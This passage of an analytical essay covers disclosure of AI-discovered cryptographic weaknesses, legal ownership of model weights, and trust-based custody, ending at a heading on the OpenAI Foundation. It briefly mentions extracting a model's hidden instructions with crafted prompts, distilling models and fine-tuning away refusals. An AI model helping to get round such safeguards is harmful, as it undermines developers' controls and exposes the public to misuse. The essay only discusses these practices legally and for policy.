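2. In December the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details someone would need to repeat the work. The journals delayed publication and asked for a way to give the full text to scientists who needed it.
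3. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of experiment. It lasted about a year.
4. In February a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a further delay.
5. In March the board looked at revised manuscripts and new evidence. It supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6.
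6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. Fouchier first had to get an export licence from the Dutch government, and *Science* published his in June.

The board could only advise, and apart from the Dutch licence, the journals decided whether to publish. The researchers were unlikely to lose credit, because both journals had the manuscripts and the field knew who had written them. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011. That also weakened the case for removing details, since some experts already knew roughly what he had done.

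Officials had trouble sharing the full text with only the right people, because they would have had to decide which of the world's flu laboratories qualified and then keep hundreds of copies secret. Mosca's inequality also fits this case badly, because health services never finish preparing for a pandemic the way a bank can finish replacing its encryption. The delay did almost nothing to help hospitals, though it gave the authors time to clarify their papers and the board time to change its mind.

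### Ways to disclose without publishing everything

A discoverer today can choose between several arrangements, or combine them:

| Mechanism | Who learns the finding first | How it protects credit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embargo with an expiry date | The discoverers and perhaps a journal | The date of submission | Some defenders will miss the deadline |
| Disclosure to affected defenders | People who can fix the problem | Records of who received it and when | Any recipient can leak it, and everyone else stays exposed |
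| Independent review panel | A few chosen experts | The panel can confirm the date | The public has to trust the panel |
| Published hash | Nobody | Proof that the text existed by a certain date | It helps no defender |

People who find flaws in software often use an embargo. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a supplier 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Cryptography needs far longer, but a date would still be useful because anyone wanting to extend the secrecy would have to explain why. OpenAI and Anthropic gave no date in December. They could set a date for an outside group to review how far the migration had progressed, instead of a date for publication.

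Disclosure to defenders works best when few people need to act. Anthropic shared its attack on HAWK with the scheme's designers in June 2026, then published it in July and notified NIST's public mailing list at the same time, according to its Frontier Red Team site. HAWK was only a candidate for standardisation, so there were no users to protect. When cryptography protects the whole internet, every bank and hospital needs to defend itself against an attack. The discoverers have to choose a few large companies whose changes will protect many others, which gives those companies a head start over their competitors.

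The Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose list of members Schneier had studied, consists of more than 20 cryptographers who came together in the last weekend of November to assess AI discoveries. Its assessment of Anthropic's lattice result, published on the same day as the papers, concluded that the attack fell far short of breaking current standards. The group advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum encryption, use the highest security level they can, and combine methods based on different mathematics. It also asked AI laboratories to report which systems had resisted attack and how hard they had tried to break them. This last request is a good one because reports of failed attacks can guide defenders without giving attackers a method, although they do show attackers which systems are not worth attacking.

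The group was meant to give measured advice, but its announcement fuelled speculation about a catastrophe, as Knodel (2026) notes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*. A permanent panel could avoid this by publishing on fixed dates, whether or not it had anything alarming to report. Eurasia Review suggests short, dated assessments that separate what experts know, what remains confidential and what people should do. It compares them with the European Space Agency's updates on the asteroid 2024 YR4 in 2025, when the estimated chance of an impact fell from 2.8% to 0.001% within a week as astronomers collected more observations.

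A researcher who agrees to wait also wants proof of having been first. A cryptographic hash can provide it without revealing the finding. A hash is a digital fingerprint of the kind that can show whether anyone has altered a weights file, and nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from it or to find two texts with the same one. The researcher writes the finding as a text m, chooses a long random number r, and publishes

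h = H(r, m)

where H is the function that produces the hash. Years later the researcher publishes r and m. Anyone can run the function again, get h, and see that the text existed on the earlier date.

Without the random number, called a salt, someone can guess the text and check the guess against the hash. On 29 November the cryptocurrency founder Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's lattice paper, posted a hash of its title without a salt. According to thezvi's timeline, someone had recovered the title by 7:10 the next morning, about eleven hours before Anthropic published the paper. With a random 256-bit salt, the guesser would also have to guess the salt, which is practically impossible.

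Even a properly posted hash doesn't show that the finding is correct or that the person who posted it made the discovery. Someone could post hashes of 50 contradictory claims and later reveal only the one that turned out to be true. A researcher who posts a hash and explains what it is for also reveals that there is something to find. A panel could reduce these problems by receiving the text privately, checking it, and keeping the hash on a confidential record until publication.

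### The case for openness

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the 2012 Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, defended continued research two days after the government's warning. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) argues that a cipher deserves confidence because it has survived many attempts to break it. The article discloses that her company, Duality Technologies, sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography. Most cryptographers would probably accept her argument, which doesn't depend on that interest.

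She considers responsible disclosure essential when a discovery threatens systems in use and people need time to respond. But she distinguishes caution about publishing from slowing the research, and she doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain a mathematical discovery. If Americans stop looking for weaknesses, someone else may find one first and keep it secret.

In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that would break RSA on a large enough quantum computer. No such machine existed, but cryptographers began designing replacements almost immediately, as AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* recounts. The NSA could tell people to adopt post-quantum standards in 2026 because researchers had been working on them for three decades. If Shor had withheld his algorithm until quantum computers were close, researchers would have started far too late.

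Secrecy can also do damage when the finding is harmless. Rumours about the lattice papers did more damage in the two weeks before publication than the papers did afterwards. The mathematician Elliot Glazer, whom thezvi quotes, blamed Anthropic and everyone who had kept the papers secret for "unnecessary panic". That seems a little harsh, since Anthropic shared them with outside cryptographers for only those two weeks and couldn't have been sure beforehand what the cryptographers would find. Thezvi adds that critics wrongly took the harmless papers as proof that the laboratories had nothing worse.

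The risk of theft counts against part of Goldwasser's argument. Intelligence officials worry that China could steal the laboratories' work and use it to break encryption, according to VandeHei. A company that continues the research creates something that a spy might steal, and security assessments suggest that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could reliably keep out a leading state agency. Shor's algorithm was also unusually safe to publish because nobody could build the machine to run it. Defenders would have much less time to respond to a weakness that an attacker could exploit by renting additional ordinary chips.

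The two sides could agree on more than the reported request for a pause suggests. Defenders learn what to replace once someone finds a weakness, and they learn little more if it is turned into a fast, working attack, which would be the most valuable thing to steal. Laboratories could therefore keep testing widely used cryptography and stop once they have enough evidence to justify replacing it. Deciding when to stop would sometimes be hard, because officials may not believe in a weakness until someone demonstrates it, and z is easier to estimate after someone has tried to build the attack. A small demonstration on a deliberately weakened version of the cipher would often convince officials.

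## What ownership of weights settles and what it leaves open

It is only partly true that a developer legally owns its model's weights, and even full ownership wouldn't settle the moral question of who should decide about release. A laboratory that keeps a model to itself usually assumes that the decision is its own, reasoning that it made the weights, so it owns them and may decide who gets them.

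### What a developer can own

A developer owns the drives that hold its weights, unless it rents them. But someone who copies the file leaves the drives where they were, so the developer also needs a right in the numbers themselves. There are five main candidates:

| Right | What it could cover | Whom it binds | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Human expression, such as the code that runs a model; probably not the weights | Anyone who copies the work | Time, usually 95 years from publication for a US company's work |
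| EU database right | A collection of data that took substantial investment; weights only arguably | Anyone who extracts or reuses a substantial part | 15 years, renewable after substantial new investment |
| Patent | A new technique, such as a training method | Anyone who uses the technique, even an independent inventor | About 20 years from the application, or a finding that the patent is invalid |
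| Trade secret | Valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, including weights | People who take it improperly, or who know or should know that someone else did | Loss of secrecy |
| Contract | Whatever the parties agree | The parties | The contract's own terms, or a court's refusal to enforce it |

Copyright is the most familiar legal basis for owning weights and probably the weakest. The US Copyright Office requires a human author with creative control over the work. Engineers choose a model's training data and methods, but an automated process sets its billions of numbers. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) concludes that weights would usually fail this test. Copyright also excludes methods of operation, and weights are valuable because of what they do.

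The best argument that copyright covers weights is that American courts protect object code, which hardly anyone can read either. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, answer that object code is translated from something a programmer wrote, while weights are not translated from any human text. Their answer is convincing, but it is still a prediction about how courts will rule. In 2023 Meta used copyright notices to get copies of its Llama model taken down, but gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest the notices. Copyright can protect the software that runs a model, but a user can often switch to other software that does the same job.

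Unlike the United States, the European Union has a separate right in databases, and Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* argues that it could cover weights. The right belongs only to people and companies based in the EU, so it might help the French developer Mistral but not OpenAI or Anthropic. It requires a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database. The EU's highest court has held that money spent creating the contents does not count, which looks like a serious obstacle to protecting weights, since training creates them. Wolters Kluwer replies that training organises numbers that already exist in the data. That seems strained, because nobody could find the finished weights by searching the training data. If the right did apply, it would also cover a version that someone else had fine-tuned, as long as a substantial part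 of the original remained.

A patent can protect a new way of training a model, but the applicant has to explain the method publicly, so a patent can't keep a dangerous method secret. The weights themselves are poor candidates for a patent. In the essay *Shadow Derivatives*, patent attorney McCabe (2026) points out that a model learns gradually and opaquely, often through use, whereas patent law centers on distinct inventive acts.

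### Why trade secrecy rewards concealment

Trade secrecy fits weights best. *Title 18* of the U.S. Code defines a trade secret as information that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret and that is valuable because other people don't know it and can't readily find it out. A well-guarded weights file should qualify, given what it costs to produce. Baake (2026) notes in *Protecting AI As a Trade Secret Can Create a ‘Goldilocks’ Problem* that courts increasingly have to decide whether models and algorithms qualify.

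Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025) raises the question of how a company can keep its technology secret while selling it to the public. It can do so mainly by hosting the model, so that customers never get the weights. It can also show the weights to an outside evaluator under a confidentiality agreement without giving up the secret, but this adds another negotiation to an arrangement that already depends on the developer's goodwill. Publishing the weights ends the secrecy immediately, so trade secret law rewards a developer for keeping a harmless model closed as much as for keeping a dangerous one closed.

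Secrecy does not excuse a company from every duty to disclose. Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models* explains that under European data protection law, people can demand meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision even when the company claims a trade secret, though they do not get the algorithm itself.

Trade secret protection also has a large gap, because under the statute independent derivation and reverse engineering are not improper ways to learn a secret. OpenAI and Anthropic found their cryptographic weaknesses separately, so neither could have used trade secret law to stop the other from publishing. Likewise, a developer that restricts a dangerous model has no claim against a less careful rival that trains an equivalent one from scratch.

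Distillation is harder to classify, because the rival does use the first company's model. Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* compares it to *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a competitor sent bots to a public insurance website and collected tens of millions of quotes. Anyone could lawfully ask for one quote, but the courts treated collecting them on that scale as misappropriation of the database behind them. A developer could argue the same about millions of fraudulent exchanges with its model. But the comparison is imperfect, because the bots recovered part of an existing database, while distillation produces a model with new weights. Courts have had few chances to decide such claims. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* describes a case in which OpenEvidence, which sells an AI tool to doctors, accused a competitor of using crafted prompts to extract its model's hidden instructions,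 but the case ended shortly after it began.

### Terms of use

Developers try to fill these gaps with contracts. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* observes that terms of service have come to govern the copying of a model's behaviour almost by accident, because intellectual property law does so little to protect the most valuable part of the system.

Making a valid contract is fairly easy. American courts generally enforce terms that the user had to click to accept, and are more reluctant to enforce terms that were only posted somewhere on the website. Henderson and Lemley see bigger obstacles after the contract is formed.

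Federal copyright law can override a contract that in effect recreates copyright, but courts disagree about when it does. In 1996 a court enforced a licence that barred commercial use of a database of telephone listings, even though nobody could own the listings. In 2022 another court rejected a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, that Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics and was trying to control their reproduction. Henderson and Lemley think that a ban on training a competing model with a chatbot's answers is very similar to Genius's claim, and that such bans are the least likely terms to survive. Terms against harmful uses, such as writing malicious code, have a better chance because they are about danger, not copying.

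A contract gives limited control over open weights because it binds only the people who agree to it. If someone downloads a model and uploads it again without the terms, the next person to download it hasn't agreed to anything. Ordinary open-source licences avoid this problem by relying on copyright, which applies even to people who never agreed to the licence. That doesn't work if the weights aren't protected by copyright.

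Other laws add little protection. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that people do not commit computer fraud merely by breaking the rules of a system they are allowed to use. Henderson and Lemley doubt that fine-tuning a downloaded model to remove its refusals would count as hacking either. The Copyright Office has said that getting around a model's guardrails does not break the law against circumventing digital locks.

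When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025, no developer had gone to court for damages or an injunction over these terms, although some had suspended accounts. A developer might not want to win such a case, because many trained their models on material from websites whose own terms forbade it, and a strong precedent could be used against them. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI are harmful and prohibit those. For dangerous models this is clearly better, because a statute also binds people who never agreed to the terms.

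McCabe has nearly the opposite worry, that contracts give developers too much control over what a model learns from its customers. A typical agreement, he says, describes the model as a service, gives customers only the immediate answers, and assigns every improvement to the developer. It also reserves all rights it doesn't mention and forbids customers to extract the model or train a competitor. No single clause contains a claim to own this learning, but together the clauses have much the same effect, which McCabe calls a "contractual derivative". Unlike a trade secret, it doesn't depend on the information being secret, and the agreement can forbid reverse engineering that trade secret law allows.

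His example is a bank that licenses a fraud-detection model. The model improves as it learns from the bank's transactions and corrections, and after the contract ends, the developer sells the improved version to the bank's competitors. McCabe would have a court ask three questions:

1. Does the contract give one party exclusive control over learning that intellectual property law leaves unprotected?
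2. Could the other party see and reasonably value what it was giving up when it signed?
3. Would enforcing the contract undermine copyright law's decision to leave useful systems and methods free for others to use?

McCabe argues that having lawyers isn't enough to protect a customer such as a bank, because even a sophisticated customer can't see changes inside a model or guess what they will be worth later, and developers rarely negotiate these clauses. He bases this on his twenty years of negotiating technology contracts, not a survey, so it is hard to tell how typical the pattern is.

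The two accounts can be reconciled because Henderson and Lemley describe what a developer could win in court, while McCabe describes what it can control in practice. The host of a model seldom needs a court, because it can close an account and keep the weights on its own servers. Its power comes more from possessing the weights than from legal title to them. If a developer loses possession, its title and terms are of little use against third parties that have no contract with it.

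### Why owning is different from deciding

Even if a court ruled that developers fully own their weights, developers wouldn't have an unlimited right to distribute them. A company that owns a patent on a drug can be forbidden to sell the drug until regulators approve it. American laboratories that own cultures of certain dangerous pathogens need federal authorisation before they send them to another laboratory. In 1979 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers that applied even to people who had acquired them lawfully before the ban, though these owners could still keep the feathers or give them away.

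Morally, owning the weights does not settle whether a developer may release them, because a release affects people who have no part in the transaction. A developer that makes something valuable may earn a claim to be paid for it, and perhaps a claim to be heard first about its future. It is hard to see how the same work could earn it the right to expose a hospital in another country to new attacks. Ownership is a better argument for withholding a model than for releasing it, since people can usually keep what they own to themselves. But ownership does not show that withholding is wise, or that the owner may run the model internally however it likes.

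Even if nobody owns the weights, that alone does not entitle everyone to them. Nobody owns a mathematical theorem, but a mathematician who proves one has no duty to publish the proof. Without copyright, someone who already has the weights is freer to copy them, but this does not oblige the developer to hand them over. A public right to receive them would need another basis, such as a statute or a condition of public funding.

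### A stolen model and an innocent downloader

A hypothetical American company has a model that is very good at breaking into computers. The company guards the weights carefully and has a valid trade secret in them. An employee copies the weights and publishes them under an invented name. A student who has no reason to suspect they were stolen downloads them.

The company can sue the employee for its losses and for any other profit the employee made from the theft. If the theft was wilful and malicious, a court can add up to twice that amount. The company normally has three years to sue after it discovers the theft, or should have discovered it. The employee could also go to prison. Stealing a trade secret while knowing or intending that it will benefit a foreign government is a separate crime under the U.S. Code, called economic espionage.

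The student has done nothing wrong by downloading the file, because misappropriation requires knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained the secret improperly. If the company then writes to explain that someone did, continuing to use the model could be misappropriation. But the company has a claim only while the file is secret, and if thousands of people have it by then, a court may decide that it no longer is. In 2004 a California appeals court lifted an order against a man who had reposted a program for unlocking DVDs, because the program had already spread widely.

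A similar case arose when Anthropic distributed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code through a public software registry. Copies were on other sites within hours. The Innovation Attorney's *The Claude Source Code Leak* argues that people who downloaded the code in the normal way had not acquired it improperly, which greatly limits Anthropic's claims against them. Their position was much like the student's, although this case involved source code rather than weights and nobody stole it.

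Property law therefore settles some of the dispute and leaves out most of what the public would want to know:

| Question | What property law says | What it leaves to safety law |
|---|---|---|
| Is the employee liable? | Yes, to the company | Whether releasing a dangerous model is also an offence against the public |
| May the student keep using the model? | Probably not after a warning, if the secret survives | Whether anyone without approval may run it |
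| Must websites remove their copies? | Only if the company still has an enforceable right | Whether the danger alone justifies removal |
| Must the company warn hospitals and banks? | Nothing | Who has to be told, and how quickly |
| Who pays if a criminal uses a copy? | Nothing | Whether the company's security was good enough, and whether it shares the liability |

Legal title has little to do with how dangerous the model is. If the company sold the student a licence, the legal dispute would end, but the model would be just as dangerous. If the company had left the file on an unprotected server, it might have no trade secret, because it hadn't taken reasonable measures to keep the file secret. Its rights would then be weakest when its carelessness had put the public most at risk. A safety rule would have to apply to the model regardless of its legal history.

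### Rival claims by authors and the public

Even if making something creates a claim to it, the developer did not make the model alone. The training data includes the work of millions of writers, programmers and artists, most of whom never agreed to its use in training.

The law on training AI models on copyrighted work is unsettled. In 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in a case against Anthropic that training a model on books was fair use and "exceedingly transformative", but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not fair use. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. A few months before the ruling, a judge in Delaware had rejected a fair use defence in a case about a legal research tool.

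Authors have a stronger claim to the weights themselves if the weights contain copies of their books. Mondaq's *Verbatim Recall in LLMs* describes how researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o only on novels by Haruki Murakami. The model then reproduced text by unrelated authors, in some cases over 80% of a book. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels had the same effect, but fine-tuning on artificial text did not. The natural explanation is that the books were already stored in the weights. European courts have disagreed about what this means in law. In November 2025 a judge in London held that an image model was not an infringing copy of the pictures it had learned from, and a week later a court in Munich held that a language model did contain copies of song lyrics it had memorised.

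Authors who win their claims could deserve payment or the removal of their work, but that would not make them suitable to decide on a model's release. A novelist has no special knowledge of whether a model can attack a power grid, and millions of authors could not realistically vote on each new customer. Similarly, the contribution of McCabe's bank might justify a share of the profits or a limit on sales to its rivals, but not a right to publish the model.

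The public has a claim to a share of the benefits, because public research and public writing helped to produce them. A government could meet this claim through taxes, cheap access or conditions on grants, none of which requires a copy of the weights. The public also has a separate claim to protection from harm, which doesn't depend on having contributed anything. People who live near a chemical plant are entitled to safe storage tanks even if they own no shares in the company. This second claim matters more for restricted models, and treating it as a kind of ownership would confuse it with the first.

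### Compensation if a government takes control

A state may want the weights for defence, or want to take them from a reckless company. The US Constitution lets the government take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide research, the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. The government could owe Monsanto money for disclosing data it had promised to keep confidential, but owed nothing for data the company submitted after the law changed to allow disclosure. A licensing law that specified in advance what developers must hand over, and what officials could do with it, would therefore cost the government less than an unexpected seizure.

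Most safety restrictions are not seizures. To decide whether a restriction requires compensation, courts usually consider how much the owner loses, what it could reasonably have expected when it invested, and what kind of action the government took. If a model would earn its developer $5 billion, the government would probably owe nothing for banning publication of the weights while letting the company keep selling hosted access. If it took a copy for its own use, the company would keep its business and might be owed roughly the price of a licence. If it took every copy and shut down the service, the claim could approach $5 billion, though a court might deduct income from sales that would have been illegal anyway.

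If the weights are neither a trade secret nor any other kind of property, the company may have a claim only to its chips and drives. That gives developers another reason to prefer secrecy to openness.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret if publication would harm national security. Each order lasts up to a year, but officials can renew it, and the applicant can claim compensation for the damage it causes. The law would not cover most weights, since developers don't try to patent them, but it shows that a government can restrict information while still recognizing the inventor's claim to it.

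### The case for property

The strongest argument for owning weights as property is that it makes clear who is responsible for them. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) considers AI agents that earn money and copy themselves after any record of their owner has disappeared. He argues that the law should assign a system to its creator whenever someone can trace it to them, because this keeps a person accountable and preserves the incentive to invest. The same reasoning supports a named owner for restricted weights. If a model belongs to humanity as a whole, it is unclear who should pay for its security or answer a court summons.

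For untraceable systems, Fagan would often give ownership to the first person to gain decrypted access and take custody, so that someone puts the system to productive use and pays tax on it. This would be risky for a dangerous model because it could reward the wrong person for opening the file. His suggestion of bounties is more promising if the finder has to surrender the weights to get paid.

Owners also have a reason to protect weights they could lose, and trade secret law strengthens it by requiring reasonable security. But an owner counts mainly its own losses. Suppose a security measure costs $30 million and reduces the chance of theft by 5 percentage points. If theft would cost the company $400 million, the measure saves it an average of $20 million, so it isn't worth buying. If the theft would also do $2 billion of damage to other people, the measure saves $120 million in total, far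 more than it costs. Ownership therefore leads the company to provide some of the security needed, but liability or a security standard has to make it provide the rest.

Finally, ownership makes arbitrary seizure harder. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman took control of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. A developer could use the same argument against a president who sent officials to collect its weights. This protects more than the shareholders, because a government that has to find a legal basis and pay compensation also has to explain itself in public. Ownership gives less protection against an order like Lutnick's letter of 12 June, which kept Fable off the market for over two weeks without taking any of Anthropic's property.

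## Trustees and other stewards: how far the analogy goes

A trustee has legal title to property but must manage it for someone else's benefit, whereas an owner can usually use it for their own. People often describe the custodian of a restricted model as a kind of trustee, because the custodian is supposed to hold something valuable without exploiting it. Developers use similar language. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), Anthropic called its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in its share prospectus.

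### The parts of a trust

Suppose a woman puts $500,000 in trust for her two children's education and names her brother as trustee. She is the settlor, the person who creates the trust and writes its terms. Her brother has legal title to the money, so the bank follows his instructions, but he has to spend it on the children, who are the beneficiaries. He owes them a duty of loyalty, which forbids him to put his own interests first, and a duty of care, which requires him to manage the money prudently. If he breaks either duty, the children can take him to court. A charitable trust serves a purpose, such as relieving poverty, instead of named people, and in the United States a state's attorney general usually enforces it.

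Courts hold trustees to a strict duty of loyalty. In an English case of 1726, a trustee held the lease of a market in Romford for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease himself. The court made him give up the lease and the profits, even though the child could not have got the lease. A trustee who stands to gain from a refusal may not try very hard to prevent one, which is a reason for the rule even if it seems harsh.

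*In trust, data* (Porcaro, 2021), a law-review essay on using trusts for data and software, gives the example of a trustee who improperly spends $10,000 of the trust's money on land and sells the land for $15,000. The profit belongs to the beneficiary, who does not have to prove any harm. A trust also keeps its property separate from the trustee's own, so if a company holding weights in trust went bankrupt, its creditors could not force their sale to the highest bidder.

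Doubts about who owns model weights need not prevent a trust. Porcaro thinks a particular copy of a database on a server can be trust property, as can the right to query it. A trust could therefore hold one encrypted copy of the weights, the drives that store it and the contractual rights to control its use.

### Fitting restricted weights into a trust

Most of the difficulty comes from the other parts:

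| Part of a trust | Education trust | Restricted weights | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlor | The mother | The developer | It may keep a copy outside the trust |
| Property | $500,000 | A copy of the weights, or a key | Others can copy or recreate it |
| Trustee | Her brother | The custodian | It may earn money from a release |
| Beneficiaries | Two children | Customers, citizens or everyone | Nobody agrees who they are, and they want different things |
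| Duties | Spend the money prudently on education | Keep the weights safe and share them when that is beneficial | Much of the risk falls on people outside the trust |
| Enforcement | The children can sue | Perhaps an attorney general | Most of the people affected cannot sue |

Two trustees can both be honest and reason correctly, yet disagree about whether to release a model because they serve different beneficiaries. Suppose a release would bring $900 million of benefits to people in one country, with expected harm from misuse of $200 million there and $1 billion elsewhere. A trustee for the people of that country should release the model, because they would gain $700 million overall. A trustee for everyone should refuse, because the world would lose $300 million.

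Even within one country, the beneficiaries may want opposite things. A hospital with a good security team would like a model that finds flaws in its software, while a hospital that takes months to install patches might prefer that nobody had it. Trustees have a duty to treat beneficiaries impartially, and Porcaro suggests that this duty could help research groups that pool their data divide the value of a discovery. Money is easy to divide, but a custodian that gives the model to only one hospital can't confine the risk to that hospital.

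Porcaro objects to "data trusts", a loose term for schemes that look after people's personal data, because trust law does nothing for outsiders whom the data may affect. His example is a registry of patients who share a chronic illness. Models built from their records could affect the treatment or job prospects of people with the same illness who never joined. The objection is stronger for restricted weights, because the outsiders include almost everyone a misused model could hurt. A trustee who was perfectly loyal to a small group of beneficiaries might have to accept the danger to everyone else.

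Porcaro also warns that a trust is hard to run if others can get the same information another way, as a rival laboratory could by training an equivalent model. A settlor who keeps a second copy creates the same problem, unless the trust's terms restrict both copies.

Trust law may be more useful against people who receive the weights legitimately and then misuse them. Porcaro suggests making the recipient of a dataset its trustee, so that the provider could claim any model the recipient built from the data without permission. The Structural Genomics Consortium, a research group, already shares laboratory reagents this way, and scientists who receive them become trustees who must not patent what they do with them. If weights were shared on similar terms, an outside evaluator that secretly distilled a model might have to surrender the resulting model, even if the developer couldn't show a loss.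 But the developer's claim could fail against someone who acquired the resulting model in good faith. The consortium thinks much of its trust's value lies in setting norms.

A developer would make an awkward trustee of its own model because it profits from selling access. The terms of a trust can allow payment, and professional trustees charge fees, but a developer's income would depend on what it decided as trustee. If it had to give up that income, as the trustee in Romford did, no developer would accept the job. An outside trustee could avoid the conflict by charging the same fee whether or not the model was released.

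### Microsoft's German data trustee

Microsoft tried a version of this separation with customer data. In 2015 it announced that customers could store their data in two data centres, in Magdeburg and Frankfurt, under the control of T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom. Microsoft's *Welcome to Azure Germany* says that access to the data required permission from the customer or T-Systems, which it called the data trustee. Even when Microsoft had permission, T-Systems supervised what it did, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Bringing Cloud Services to Germany Using Data Trustee Model*.

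Deutsche Telekom marketed the service to companies and public bodies subject to strict German privacy rules. According to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft is discontinuing the German data trustee model*, the service was also meant to protect customers from illegal access by government agencies. At the time, Microsoft was fighting an American warrant for emails it stored in Ireland, so customers had reason to worry about data controlled by an American company. Microsoft's German announcement emphasised that the trustee was an independent company under German law.

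The arrangement did not last long. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers in August 2018, and in September 2020 it announced that the service would close on 29 October 2021. It attributed the change to customers' evolving needs and offered new German data centres with full connections to its global network. Cherry (2018), in *Microsoft to Control Future Data Centers in Germany*, reported that Deutsche Telekom would not be the trustee for these.

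Nextcloud's forum post *Microsoft and Telekom no longer offer cloud storage under German jurisdiction* relays a less flattering explanation from the newspaper Handelsblatt, which reported that the service was overpriced, unpopular and had cost Microsoft more than €100 million. Nextcloud sells a competing product, so its account should be read with some caution. But Microsoft's own documentation warned that the German version might lack some services and features, and customers probably disliked paying more for it.

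T-Systems had an easier job than a custodian of restricted weights would have. Its beneficiaries were identifiable customers who had chosen the service and could approve access to their own data. Its duties came mainly from contracts, since German law has no exact equivalent of the English trust. The project seems to have failed for commercial reasons, not because T-Systems betrayed anyone. A commercial failure is still discouraging for weights, because the main beneficiary of their custody is the public, which isn't a paying customer.

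The German service also had a technical weakness. Nextcloud concedes in its post that a foreign government could perhaps have forced Microsoft to put a back door in the software T-Systems ran. An independent custodian that relied on the developer's software to store or run a model would have the same weakness, unless it could inspect every update.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has an actual trust, but it holds stock. Anthropic's original explanation, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describes a purpose trust under Delaware law with five trustees who have no financial interest in the company. Its purpose, like Anthropic's, is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees can elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors through a special class of stock, Class T, which the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic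 Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) calls the foundation of the trust.

None of Anthropic's public descriptions of the trust gives it the model weights, a decryption key or a direct veto over a release. The company wrote that it expected the board to make the important decisions. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* filed on 26 October 2026, the trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, but its stock otherwise has no vote on ordinary shareholder matters and no claim on profits. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't directly dismiss the chief executive either. To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace them. Replacing them could work as a threat, but it would be slow in an emergency.

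Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions under terms that Anthropic has not disclosed. Anthropic's own explanation mentions only a right to notice of actions that could significantly alter the company. Both accounts could be correct if the trust agreement contains a veto, but *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the agreement isn't public.

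On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the prospectus did not make clear who has the final say over releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told him he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board. Public evidence shows that the trust appoints directors but does not establish whether the trust can also block a release.

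The listing strengthened the founders' position, because the prospectus provided for a single share that gives a company run by the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The trust's majority may also be weaker than it looks. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a seven-person board on which the trust elects three directors and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that person requires the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control.

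HeadTopics is a news aggregator, so its account of the seventh seat is not conclusive, though the prospectus says that the trust "generally" has its powers over directors. If the account is right, the trustees can't install a new majority while the founders object. They could replace three directors but would need at least one more vote to stop a release.

Stockholders may be able to change the trust as well. From the beginning, Anthropic included provisions it called "failsafe", which let a large enough supermajority of stockholders alter the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Fortune (2026) reported in June that investors could end the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026) read the prospectus and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic defended the failsafe as a precaution in case the experiment went wrong.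 That is sensible for a new kind of company, but less reassuring if the trustees are supposed to protect the public from the same stockholders.

The public also has no obvious way to enforce the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the trust's legal designers, who explain that the company can enforce the agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Without public enforcement, a trust meant to benefit humanity depends heavily on its trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first five, and trustees elect their successors. Kahn (2026) reports a recent addition in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Frazier called reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

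The trust can request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and it still has some influence over safety through directors it elected. Two of them, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, made up the board's safety and risk committee at the time of the October filing. There is no sign that the trust's powers have changed in the weeks since the listing.

### The OpenAI Foundation

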